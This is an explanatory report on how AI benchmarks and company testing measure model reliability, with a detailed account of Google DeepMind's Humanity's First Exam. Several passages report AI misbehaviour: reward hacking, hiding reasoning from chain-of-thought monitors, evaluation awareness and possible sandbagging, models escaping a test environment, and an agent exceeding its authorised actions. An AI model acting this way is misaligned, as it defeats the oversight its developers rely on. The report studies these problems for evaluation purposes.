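# Industry AI benchmarks and open evaluation competitions: do they make models more reliable?

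## What is a benchmark, and what makes a model reliable?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and people use it to compare models. Most models discussed here are large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and write answers to what users type. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and other large technology firms build benchmarks for their own models, publish some of those benchmarks, and run or enter public competitions. A higher score is evidence that a model can do more of the tasks on the test. Whether the model also fails less often, or less badly, when people rely on it depends a good deal on how the test works and on what "reliable" means.

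### The parts of a benchmark

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) has most of the usual parts of a benchmark. It tests customer-service agents, which are language models that can act through software tools, for instance by looking up an order and refunding it. It has 115 tasks for an invented online shop and 50 for an invented airline. In one shop task, a second language model plays a customer, Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. If she can make only the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The agent talks to her, consults the shop's written policy and changes the shop's database. The agent isn't given the reference answer, which is the one correct change to the database (the return of the bottle) and the two sums the agent must mention, 54.04 and 41.64.

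The scoring rule gives 1 if the final database matches the reference exactly and the agent's replies contain both sums, and 0 otherwise. A computer can apply it instantly, without a grader's judgment. But Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can still score 1 if it breaks the shop's policy by issuing the return without first getting the customer's confirmation.

Much of the work goes into making sure that each task has exactly one right outcome. Yao and colleagues drafted an instruction, had GPT-4 Turbo try it, checked the transcript for ambiguities, then rewrote the instruction and tried again. They ran every shop task more than 40 times and looked closely at those the model rarely or never solved. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a later audit that still found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, some of them in the reference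 answers. When a reference answer is wrong, an agent that solves the task correctly is marked as failing, and if it was rightly confident, it also looks overconfident.

Other tasks need different scoring rules. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) presented HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems with an average of 7.7 unit tests each. Each unit test runs the model's program on some input and checks the output. Earlier evaluations usually compared the text of the program with a reference solution. But two programs can do the same job and look nothing alike, and when Chen and colleagues computed text-similarity scores, programs that did not work often scored higher than working ones.

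Unit tests can't grade a business report, and human graders are slow and their verdicts vary. Many benchmarks therefore use a model judge, a language model that grades another model's answers, often against a list of criteria. Surface features can fool a model judge. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) found that a judge could correctly reject a faulty program, then accept it after researchers added code that only made it look more complicated.

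The harness is the software that gives a model its tasks and tools and records its answers. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026), a test of causal reasoning with data, runs each model in an isolated computing environment with no network connection, starts a new conversation for every task and has the model save its answer in a file. A separate program then grades the answer against a private answer key. Small grading decisions affect scores. *CausalDS* counts a missing answer as a failure on right-or-wrong tasks but leaves it out of the error figures on numerical ones. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of 507 business tasks, counts a crash of the test system as a failed attempt. A score therefore describes a model together with its harness. Agreed practice is only beginning to emerge, according to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call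 for comments from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

Models learn from text on the internet, so once a benchmark's items are public, the next model may have been trained on them, answers included. Researchers call this contamination. Chen and colleagues wrote their problems by hand to avoid it, because more than ten public code repositories already held solutions to problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces. A common remedy is a private set, test items that the organisers withhold from developers. Google DeepMind's Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) released only about a fifth of the prompts in *Humanity's First Exam*, a test of easy questions, and PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a government scheme that tests models on data their developers have not seen. However, outsiders cannot audit a private set as they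 could the airline tasks, which Yao and colleagues had published.

### Company tests, rankings and contests

An internal benchmark is kept within the company that uses it. Its engineers can run it on every trial version of a model and add tests based on recent customer complaints. Outsiders learn the result only if the company announces it, and they can't check it. A published benchmark is open for others to run. For example, OpenAI researchers wrote HumanEval to measure their own code-writing model, Codex, and then released it. They also ran it on models from other groups.

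A leaderboard is a public ranking of models, by benchmark score or by users' votes. Many leaderboards combine several benchmarks, so the ranking depends partly on how they are combined. *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes how Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks models, calculates its main index. Version 5.0 averages nine tests and gives a quarter of the weight each to office work, coding, science and general questions. One test with 91 office tasks carries 15% of the total weight, while another with 657 tasks carries 5%. Tests with private items make up 60% of the weight. Some tests run each question once, and others run it three or five times. These choices are defensible, but different weights could change which model ranks first.

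A competition adds rules, a deadline and usually a prize. Entrants may submit models or tests. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that the company paired its benchmark with a three-week contest on the data-science site Kaggle, with $50,000 for people who find tasks that leading models still fail. Other contests involve red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model fail or misbehave so that its makers can fix the faults. Red-teamers can adapt to each reply, whereas a benchmark's tasks stay fixed. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government bodies that test AI, leaves red-teaming out of its guidance on benchmark practice.

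Every test has a limited number of questions, and users will ask others. NIST's report AI 800-3 therefore separates accuracy on a benchmark's own items from "generalized accuracy", which is accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. It estimates generalized accuracy for 22 models on three benchmarks. When a test has only a few dozen items, a tester can know a model's exact score on them and still have only a rough idea of how it would do on thousands of similar questions.

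### Four dimensions of reliability

In engineering, reliability has long meant the probability that a system does its job without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. NIST defines it similarly for AI, as the "ability of an item to perform as required, without failure", over a given time, according to a comment to the agency from researchers at Princeton University. Rabanser and colleagues, also at Princeton, think the engineering definition does not yet work for AI agents. Nobody can list in advance the requests an agent will meet, and its surroundings change as software and data change. It is also often unclear what counts as a failure, since an agent may reach the right result by a forbidden route. Rabanser and colleagues surveyed practice in aviation, nuclear power, car-making and similar fields, and propose as a working substitute four concerns that recur there under different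 names: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

Consistency means getting the same result when nothing has changed. Suppose a customer asks an airline's AI agent for a refund, and in five identical trials the agent approves it three times and refuses it twice. Two passengers with the same claim could then get different answers. Language models vary partly because they choose words by a weighted random draw. Rabanser and colleagues turned the draw off where they could, but results still varied, which they attribute to causes such as rounding differences and server load. They score consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful attempts. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds, 0 if it succeeds half the time, and 0.04 for the refund agent. An agent that always fails also scores 1, because they want to measure consistency separately from skill. They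 also check whether the agent takes similar steps and uses similar amounts of computing each time.

A robust agent keeps working when conditions shift a little. A less robust one might book the right flight to New York when a traveller asks for "Friday morning" but choose the wrong date when a colleague writes "Friday AM". The measure here is accuracy on reworded requests divided by accuracy on the original wording, capped at 1. Similar ratios measure robustness to tool faults, such as a web search that times out, and to format changes, such as a database that starts writing its dates differently.

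A system is predictable if its users can tell beforehand when it is likely to fail. For example, a software team might let an agent block any code change that it is more than 85% sure contains a bug. If the agent is right only 55% of the time when it is 90% sure, it could block dozens of good changes. Such an agent is poorly calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence doesn't match how often it is right. A well-calibrated agent can still be unhelpful. If it is 70% sure of every warning and right 70% of the time, the team can't use its confidence to choose which warnings to check. Rabanser and colleagues use a version of the Brier score because it penalises both faults. The score is 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence (from 0 to 1) and outcome (0 or 1).

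Rabanser and colleagues define safety narrowly, as how much harm an agent's failures do. Two agents that file an office's documents might each get 80% of their jobs right, but one occasionally puts a file in the wrong folder, while the other has twice permanently deleted documents from a shared drive. To calculate the safety score, the researchers multiply the share of tasks in which the agent breaks a set rule by the average severity of those breaches, then subtract the result from 1. A minor breach counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a grave one as 1. An agent with minor breaches in 10% of its tasks therefore gets the same score, 0.975, as one with grave breaches in 2.5%. The researchers also report the two factors separately, and they leave safety out of their overall reliability average because a rare catastrophe would barely change it.

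Rabanser and colleagues distinguish reliability from capability. A model that was always right would also be reliable, but they argue that current models are far from that point on realistic tasks. In their tests of 15 models, reliability improved much less than accuracy did. They concede that people do not always want every dimension of reliability. For example, a brainstorming tool so consistent that it produces the same ideas every time is not much use.

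In debates about AI, "safety" usually covers more than limiting the harm from failed tasks. It also includes refusing dangerous requests, resisting people who try to trick the model, and staying within the limits its operators have authorised. A model can be highly consistent but unsafe in this sense if, for example, it gives working instructions for a poison to everyone who asks. The Princeton score partly covers this broader sense because it counts broken rules even where no harm follows, so an airline agent that skips the identity check loses marks even if the caller is genuine. But Rabanser and colleagues leave out deliberate attacks and the model's values, and they warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user does not share. PYMNTS mentions reports that OpenAI models escaped their testing environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform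 where developers share models. Measuring how often a model mishandles refunds would be a poor way to predict such an incident.

### Counting repeated successes

Some researchers, including Kelly and colleagues, define reliability narrowly as consistently correct output, which is the easiest part of reliability to measure. The basic measure is pass@1, the share of tasks a model gets right in a single attempt, averaged over attempts. Two other measures cover repeated attempts: pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task is right, which rises as k increases, and pass^k, the chance that all k are right, which falls.

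pass@k suits work in which someone can check the attempts and keep a good one. Chen and colleagues used it for programming, where the unit tests pick out the program that works. Codex solved 28.8% of the HumanEval problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k with customer service in mind, where the agent has to get the same request right for one customer after another.

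If a model has probability p of solving a given task, and the attempts are independent, then for that task:

pass@1 = p

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

The benchmark's figure is the average over all tasks. In practice nobody knows p. The tester makes n attempts at each task, finds that c of them are right, and imagines drawing k of the n attempts at random. Write C(n,k) for the number of ways to choose k things from n. Of these draws, C(n−c,k) contain only wrong attempts and C(c,k) contain only right ones, which gives the estimators:

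pass@1 = c/n

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c,k)/C(n,k)

pass^k = C(c,k)/C(n,k)

If eight of ten attempts are right and k = 4, there are 210 possible draws of four attempts. All four are right in 70 of those draws, so the estimate of pass^4 is 33.3%. The estimate of pass@4 is 100%, since only two attempts failed and any draw of four must include a success. Chen and colleagues show that replacing p with c/n in the simpler formula gives a biased estimate of pass@k. The same shortcut would give 41.0% for pass^4 here. Because p^k curves upward, a lucky run of attempts raises the result by more than an equally unlucky run lowers it. On average, the shortcut makes pass^k too high and pass@k too low.

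Two models can both average 95% if Model A is right 95% of the time on every task, while Model B always solves 95% of the tasks and never solves the rest.

| | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | over 99.99% | 81.5% |
| Model B | 95% | 95% | 95% |

For Model A, pass@4 is 1 − 0.05^4 and pass^4 is 0.95^4. For Model B, both are 0.95, because it gets the same result every time it repeats a task. Models with the same average accuracy can therefore differ in consistency. On 100 tasks, each model makes about five mistakes per run. Model B fails the same five tasks every time, while Model A's failures vary from run to run, so over four runs it will fail about 18 or 19 tasks at least once. If someone checks the answers, Model A is better, because a second or third try will almost certainly work. If nobody does, Model B is better, provided its owners find the five tasks and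 give them to a person.

A model with average accuracy a has a pass^k between a^k and a. Pass^k equals a^k if the model has the same chance of solving every task, and a if it always solves some tasks and never solves the rest. Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o solved about 61% of the shop tasks in one attempt and had a pass^8 of about 25%. With a 61% chance on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%, so it must have solved some tasks almost every time and others rarely.

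Leban and colleagues' results include a real example of two models with nearly equal averages. Over three runs of 34 right-or-wrong tasks, GPT-5.5 passed 81.0% and Claude Opus 4.8 passed 81.4%. Claude Opus 4.8 passed more tasks in all three runs (76.5% against 70.6%), while GPT-5.5 passed more tasks at least once (94.1% against 88.2%). Each of these last two gaps is only two tasks, too few to say which model is steadier.

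Many papers report only pass@1, often from a single run, a practice that *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticizes. With one attempt per task, Model A and Model B both get about 95 tasks right and 5 wrong, so no formula applied to those results can tell the models apart.

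## How do large firms use benchmarks while building a model?

Companies run benchmarks on a model long before they publish its scores. Development teams use benchmarks to choose between candidate models, set targets for training, find failures, and decide whether to release the model. The same set of tasks can serve all four purposes, but once a team has trained a model on that set, a high score on it is weak evidence that the model is ready for users.

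### Choosing between candidates

Before releasing a model, a firm usually trains several versions, perhaps with different mixes of data, runs the same tests on all of them and continues with the best. Many teams also use side-by-side ratings, in which people see two versions' answers to the same request and pick the one they prefer.

Choosing between candidate models by their test results raises reliability if the tests give higher scores to reliable models. Suppose one candidate solves 84% of the tasks every time and never solves the rest, while another has an 88% chance on every task. The second scores higher on pass@1, which measures success on a single attempt, but on pass^4, which requires success on all four attempts, it scores 60% against the first candidate's 84%. A team building an agent that works unattended might well prefer the first. Side-by-side ratings don't measure this consistency,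 because the rater sees only one answer from each model. They may also favour a confident wrong answer over a hesitant right one.

Picking the top scorer also inflates the score. If ten candidates each have a 90% chance of solving every task in a set of 200, the highest score will be about 93% on average through luck alone, and the winner will fall back to about 90% when retested. Companies that privately enter many versions in a public leaderboard and publish only the best one benefit from the same effect.

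An average score can also rise even as the model gets worse at some tasks. If a new version solves 30 tasks that the old one failed and fails 20 that the old one solved, its score goes up, but the product is worse for a customer who depends on one of those 20. Engineers call a newly failed task a regression, and they look for regressions by comparing versions task by task. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), the company has released ASSERT, free software that turns a written description of how a system should behave into tests that developers can run.

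### Training towards a score

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Any benchmark with automatic scoring can supply the scores. If a model solves a certain kind of problem in three attempts out of ten, this training can push it towards ten out of ten, which makes the model more consistent. Developers can also reward calibration, for instance by deducting more points for a confident wrong answer than for an admission of doubt.

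However, training reinforces whatever the grader rewards, including behavior it rewards by mistake. For example, τ-bench's scoring rule doesn't penalize an agent for skipping the customer's confirmation. This flaw is small in a test, but training on the same rule could teach the agent to skip the confirmation every time, since asking takes extra steps and doesn't raise the score. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model gets a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task.

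Google keeps some of its measurements out of training. *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi's review of the documents Google published about that model, quotes Google's policy on the automatic monitors that read the model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers. Google avoids training the model directly against these monitors or using their output as a training signal. If training penalised suspicious working, the model might stop writing it out but continue the behaviour, which the monitors would then miss. Google also scans its training environments for weaknesses and hardens them. It classes this work as control, the measures that limit the damage a misbehaving model can do, but thezvi considers it equally a matter of alignment, because a vulnerable training environment is the easiest way to reinforce bad behaviour.

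A team that trains a model on one set of tasks needs a different set to test it. Higher scores on the training tasks may come from a general skill or from familiarity with those tasks, and the team can only tell which by testing the model on new ones.

### Finding out what goes wrong

If a model averages 90% on a benchmark, engineers might learn what to fix from the failed 10%, if the failures cluster in long documents, say, or in one language. The average alone doesn't show this. Eureka and ADeLe, two projects by Microsoft researchers, analyse results in more detail than an average does.

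An AI assistant can give a factually correct answer that is wrong for a particular user because the user left out a relevant detail. Before releasing Copilot Health, a part of its Copilot assistant that answers medical questions, Microsoft considered a user who describes harmless-sounding calf pain but doesn't mention a recent long-haul flight. The team therefore designed the assistant to ask follow-up questions. More than 250 licensed clinicians, along with members of the public, judged its clarity, tone, helpfulness and safety. Microsoft's account gives no figure for how often the assistant now asks the relevant question.

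A team could turn the calf-pain case into a test. The request would leave out the flight, and the scoring rule would require the assistant to ask about recent travel. A doctor would check both. Engineers could then add variants that involve a long bus journey, change the order of the sentences, or use Spanish, so that a model can't pass by recognising one phrase. A question and its close variants form a prompt family.

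Internal test sets typically combine real failures, tasks written by experts and synthetic variants of both. To find real failures and ways to improve its models, Google (2026) collects user feedback, studies usage logs and watches social media after a launch. Microsoft has automated much of the task writing. Its system breaks a defined risk into parts, generates requests that probe each part, labels the answers and calculates a score, while policy and subject experts oversee the work.

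Test sets built from user complaints under-represent failures that users don't notice, such as false answers they believe. Fifty variants of one complaint still cover only one kind of failure, and engineers may fix it without fixing similar failures. The grading can also be wrong. Microsoft reports that its research group on evaluation, the Sociotechnical Alignment Center, found significant flaws in common red-teaming measures and in tests graded by a model, and that these flaws can lead to unreliable conclusions about safety.

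Firms have good reasons to keep most of this material secret. Secrecy helps keep test items out of training data, and items taken from user logs may contain private information. A list of requests that slip past a filter would help attackers, and some questions about biological weapons are dangerous in themselves. A good test set is also worth money to a competitor.

### Deciding whether to release

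Before a launch, the firm has to decide whether the test results are good enough. Setting a pass mark in advance makes it harder for a team under pressure to explain away a bad result. But a pass mark only protects users if the test covers the failures that would hurt them and the firm is willing to call off the launch when the model fails.

In September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model fell short in internal alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The model did not reliably limit itself to actions it was authorised to take. An ordinary coding benchmark could easily miss this fault, because an agent that changes files it was told to leave alone can still produce a program that passes every unit test. The decision is good evidence that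 internal tests can stop a release. It doesn't show how often firms go ahead after a bad result, since outsiders are less likely to hear about those cases. Withholding a model also doesn't by itself fix the fault.

### How Google tested Gemini 4 Argon

Google's public documents cover much of this process for one recent model, Gemini 4 Argon. They include a 14-page model card, which is a developer's description of a model, and a separate 217-page safety report. Google's model cards are meant to cover known limitations, safeguards and safety performance, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025). A newer model, Gemini 4 Carbon, went first to people who defend computer systems against attack, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). Google DeepMind's public list, *Model cards*, had no entry for Carbon on 23 November 2026.

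Google tests its models in layers, as Google DeepMind's *Imagen 4 Model Card* describes for an image generator. The development team compares the new model with its predecessor. Specialist teams independent of the developers then write and run "assurance" tests on topics such as child safety. Red-teamers look for faults throughout development, and their findings help Google decide what the other tests should cover. Finally, an internal council reviews the results. The assurance tests are the most useful part, because developers have less chance to tune the model to tests they cannot see. For Argon, Google lists a similar mix of tests during training, tests for deployment, human and automated red-teaming, and ethics and safety reviews.

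Google reports the results of its development tests in a standard format. The safety figures in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* come only from automated tests, without human ratings or red-teaming, and show the change in percentage points from an earlier model. Readers can see from these figures whether a model has become worse, but not how good it is, because a two-point fall in rule-breaking answers could mean a drop from 12% to 10% or from 2.5% to 0.5%.

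According to Google's figures, Argon improved almost everywhere. It produced less forbidden content than Gemini 3.1 Pro, cut the rate of hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) by more than two thirds, and resisted prompt injection (instructions hidden in material it reads) in most test scenarios. thezvi accepts that Argon is clearly stronger and probably among the best at resisting prompt injection, but objects to how Google presents some results. Google sometimes compares Argon with Gemini 3.1 Pro and sometimes with Gemini 3.8 Flash, and Argon always beats the model chosen. The clearest example is sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. Google also reports that the red-teaming results "satisfied required launch thresholds", but doesn't say how demanding those thresholds were.

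Google uses a separate procedure for the gravest risks. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines levels of ability at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. A high score on tests of these abilities is a warning, while a low score is reassuring only if the testers have drawn out the model's best performance, a step called elicitation. Google decides what to test for by working out how an attacker might use the model. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind concedes that its estimates of the harm that could result are highly uncertain because there are few past cases to learn from.

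After testing Argon, Google could not rule out that, without safeguards, the model was approaching the point where it could give significant help with major cyberattacks or biological weapons. Google also could not rule out that the model could evade human oversight. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on independent outside testing for cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also has a section on cheating and overreach, such as pressing on with a task that can't be done.

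Google also examined evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, and whether Argon underperformed on purpose. thezvi reports that evaluation awareness was much higher in Argon than before, and that the evidence was mixed on how much this affected the results. In one passage he quotes, Argon rejects the idea of hijacking a compiler, the program that turns code into working software, because it would become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper. Argon behaved well in that test, but the reason it gave might not apply outside research.

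The results changed how Google released the model. Google first gave Argon to a set of trusted cyber defenders and took part in the US government's voluntary scheme for access to models before release, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet*. Before opening Argon to everyone, Google wanted stronger protection against misuse and prompt injection, better monitoring for misaligned behaviour, and more secure sandboxes, the closed environments in which agents run. Google says that an internal Google DeepMind forum called Launch Review approves model releases. Its members weigh many tests together instead of applying one pass mark. thezvi thinks such overall judgments work in a company with a strong safety culture but fail completely in one that only wants to look safe. He considers the major laboratories' decisions reasonable so far.

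### How Microsoft tested its image models

Microsoft has described how it tested MAI-Image-1, a model launched in autumn 2025 that makes pictures from written descriptions. The main risks were violence, nudity and harm to children. The team first tested the model without outside filters. When testers used jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's safeguards, it produced a limited number of harmful images. The team then turned on filters that check both the request and the finished picture, and ran its internal collection of hostile requests. A few borderline pictures got through, so the engineers added more detectors.

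The team then tested the improved filters on a public benchmarking platform. This was sensible, since filters built around one set of requests may work only on that set. The filters blocked additional images, and Microsoft describes the remaining cases as highly ambiguous. A final review found that the model sometimes drew children without being asked to, for example in response to "people jumping on a trampoline". The team made the filter more sensitive, accepting that it would also block some harmless images.

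The team tested the model with and without filters, which showed that most of the improvement Microsoft describes came from the filters. The underlying model still had the weaknesses found in the first test, although Microsoft had also removed explicit violence and sexual material involving children from its training data. Users of Bing Image Creator, the company's image generator, benefit from the whole system, but someone running the model alone would not.

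For MAI-Image-2, launched in spring 2026, the same team built a platform that generates safety tests automatically, because human experts could not try every harmful request by hand. People still reviewed more than 2,000 images. Microsoft reports that very few were potentially harmful, that those few were ambiguous (a fully clothed child crying with a toy, for instance), and that they appeared at random. It concluded that the risk was low. That may be right for common faults, but 2,000 images are too few to assess rare ones well. If a fault never appears in a random sample of 2,000, then at the usual 95% confidence level its true rate could still be as high as about 0.15%, or 1,500 faulty images in a million.

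Microsoft's language model MAI-Thinking-1 can do far more than generate images, so its list of risks was longer and included cyberattacks and the misuse of agents. Microsoft first gave the model to a small group of customers, then expanded testing and released a public preview in August 2026. Across its products, the company also used ten outside firms for general risk testing and red-teaming, and eight firms and government institutes with expertise in areas like biological, chemical and cyber weapons. It has testing agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute.

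Some faults were discovered only after release. Outside researchers found that attackers could use Copilot to open files without leaving a trace in the standard audit log, which customers rely on to see who opened what. Microsoft searched more than 90 million entries in another set of logs, found no evidence that anyone had been harmed, and fixed the fault. A benchmark that grades Copilot's answers would not have revealed it, because the answers could be good even when the log was incomplete.

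### What outsiders cannot check

Model cards are useful evidence of what a company claims to have tested, and a false claim could embarrass it later, but they are weaker evidence of how reliable the model is. Samadi argues in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* that laboratories compress their internal evidence into scorecards and statements about thresholds, then tie these to their own policies, and that the form of the documents affects what a reader can test. For Gemini 3 Pro, the material is spread over a model card, a safety report and a supplement on methods. It can be hard even to find out how a test works. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, a model card from August 2026, refers readers to the previous version's card for the evaluation approach. That card, *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, refers them to the card for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

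Companies also decide when to publish. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google promised to disclose its models' capabilities, limitations and risk assessments openly. Fortune (2025) found in April 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro was already available without a model card, although a spokesperson said that Google had tested it before release. When the card appeared, it lacked red-teaming results. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert, told Fortune that Google might not have finished its safety tests, or might have a new policy of withholding results until all users had access to a model. People outside the company could not tell which explanation was right. Google now discloses much more, as the length of the Argon report suggests, but thezvi often had no way to judge what the report's scores meant.

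Outsiders can run the tests that a firm publishes. Google DeepMind's *Evals* lists several, including DeepSearchQA, which has 900 difficult research tasks, and the FACTS factuality tests. Outsiders cannot run a firm's internal tests, so they have to trust its account of the questions, grading and pass marks. They also cannot see whether the firm left out a test because it disliked the result, or whether it tested exactly the version that customers use. Some claims are worded too vaguely to check. Microsoft reports that Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and manage calendars, has a "higher degree of resistance" to attacks, but it gives no figure and does not say what the resistance is higher than.

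A government institute can test a model independently, but the firm may not want to hand over its model and the institute may not want to reveal its questions. Google DeepMind has piloted double-blind testing with Singapore's AI Safety Institute, in which the institute keeps its questions hidden from Google and Google keeps the model hidden from the institute. The firm therefore can't train on the questions or adjust its filters to them, and the institute can't copy the model. This makes a good score more believable than one from a test the firm wrote itself. But someone still has to check the questions for errors, and neither Google nor the public can do that while the questions are hidden.

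## Can the best models get easy questions right every time?

No model has yet got the easy questions in *Humanity's First Exam* right every time. Google DeepMind published the test, which has 544 prompts, 112 of them public, on 24 November 2026. The best of the 18 models tested, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, got 97.8% of the prompts right in a single attempt. Its score fell to 92.4% when Kelly and colleagues required right answers to four related prompts, four times each.

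The name reverses that of *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a test of some 2,700 questions at the limits of expert knowledge. Kelly and colleagues argue that most benchmarks measure the hardest tasks a model can do and don't show the easy ones it still sometimes gets wrong. Some earlier tests repeated each question and others varied it, but the researchers know of none that did both with elementary text and image tasks.

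### How Google DeepMind chose the questions

Kelly and colleagues started with embarrassing mistakes that people shared on X and Reddit after new models came out. They built a trial set of 500 prompts from social media, public lists of failures and elementary-level exams. Prompts under broad headings such as "logical reasoning" turned out to test several skills at once, so the team sorted the trial set into 23 narrower skills, such as counting objects, basic arithmetic and following strict formatting instructions. Then they wrote new questions that could not have been in any model's training data.

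Each new question, or seed prompt, had to test a single skill and pass three yes-or-no checks. Simplicity meant that the task and the mistake were easy to explain. Relatability meant that people could solve the task by looking or by common sense. "Shock value" meant that a failure would seem absurd in a model capable of advanced mathematics.

Each seed also had to draw at least one wrong answer in 20 attempts. In May and June 2026, the team ran each candidate four times on each of five models: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. 321 seeds met every condition, and the final test has 136 families covering 20 of the 23 skills.

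*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) describes a family as a seed question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. One public prompt shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them (the answer is 4). A family built around it might also ask how many mugs do have steam, show bowls of soup instead, or rearrange the table. A model that counts the mugs correctly but miscounts the bowls can't count reliably.

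Rojas reports that 79 families (316 prompts) include pictures and the other 57 (228 prompts) are text only. The number of families per skill varies widely, with 13 on following strict instructions, three on arithmetic and two on cause and effect.

### How one wrong answer affects a family's score

The testers gave each model every prompt six times, with no standing instructions, web search or ability to run code. As Faisal explains, a model passes a family only if it answers each of the four prompts correctly in four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers. Kelly and colleagues call this measure family pass^4, which extends Yao and colleagues' pass^k from a single task to a whole family.

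Five right answers out of six give an estimated pass^4 of 5/15, or one third, because only five of the 15 possible draws of four attempts avoid the wrong one. The standard estimators give the following for a single prompt:

| Right answers out of six | Estimate of pass^4 | Estimate of pass@4 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 33.3% | 100% |
| 4 | 6.7% | 100% |
| 3 | 0% | 100% |
| 2 | 0% | 93.3% |
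| 1 | 0% | 66.7% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

Suppose a model gets three prompts in a family right every time and the fourth right five times out of six. It has given 23 right answers out of 24, an accuracy of 95.8%. The estimated chance of 16 right answers is the product of the four estimates of pass^4, which is 1 × 1 × 1 × 1/3 = 1/3. The one wrong answer has therefore lowered the family's score from 1 to 1/3. Averaging the four estimates would give 83.3%, but that would give credit for passing part of a family, which the rule doesn't allow.

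The Family Reliability Gap is family pass@4 minus family pass^4. Faisal describes it as the difference between solving a family at least once and solving it every time. In the example, family pass@4 is 100%, so the gap is about 67 percentage points.

A perfect family pass@4 is impressive if the model must solve each of the four prompts at least once. With the estimators above, the model would then need at least three right answers out of six on every prompt in the test. If one right answer anywhere in the family is enough, a perfect score is easy to get, and a model could reach it while failing the same variant every time.

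### The results

The top five models got between 96% and 98% of prompts right in a single attempt, and all five had a family pass@4 of 100%. Their average family pass^4 was 85.8%. Faisal gives figures for several models:

| Model | Company | pass@1 | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 97.3% | |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 96.8% | |
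| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | | 73.7% |

The weakest of the 18 models had a family pass^4 of 18.6%. The models' Family Reliability Gaps ranged from 7.6 points, for Astra, to 80.1 points. Kelly and colleagues show 12 of the models in more detail, four each from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The lowest family pass@4 among those 12 is 98.5%, so a buyer who looked only at that measure could hardly tell them apart.

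News reports have sometimes misread the scores. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, writes that the best model still gets roughly one in 13 easy questions wrong. That figure is the share of question families in which the model makes at least one mistake. On a single attempt, Astra gets about one question in 45 wrong.

Astra's mistakes are also heavily clustered. If it had a 97.8% chance of answering each prompt correctly, it would get 16 right answers in a row only 70% of the time, well below its actual 92.4%. Assuming that Google used the estimators above, the two scores allow a rough estimate of how many families contained mistakes. A family pass^4 of 92.4% means that Astra lost credit worth about 10.3 of the 136 families. Any family with a wrong answer loses at least two thirds of its credit, so between 11 and 15 families contained a mistake.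 Astra gave about 72 wrong answers out of 3,264, so those families averaged about five or more each. In the other 121 or more families, it was right all 24 times.

The best model is less erratic than the headline suggests. It fails repeatedly in a few weak spots, so asking it the same question twice may well produce the same mistake.

### Why pictures cause most of the mistakes

Visual perception errors account for 73% of wrong answers. According to Rojas, 31% of all wrong answers come from misjudging a position, direction or path in a picture, and another 23% come from miscounting objects. Only 58% of the prompts include pictures. Since visual errors can occur only on those prompts, their error rate must be at least about twice the rate on text-only prompts.

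In another public prompt, the model has to list the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign. The correct answer is green, yellow, white, blue, blue. The model must find the words, count to the third letter of each, match a colour to it and keep the order, and a mistake at any step makes the whole answer wrong.

Kelly and colleagues also found that models do better when they reason for longer before answering, but the gains are far smaller on visual perception than on text and symbolic tasks. A likely reason is that a model can go back over every word of a text question, but with a picture it reasons from what it has already taken in. If it has counted five mugs without steam when there are four, reasoning for longer won't help.

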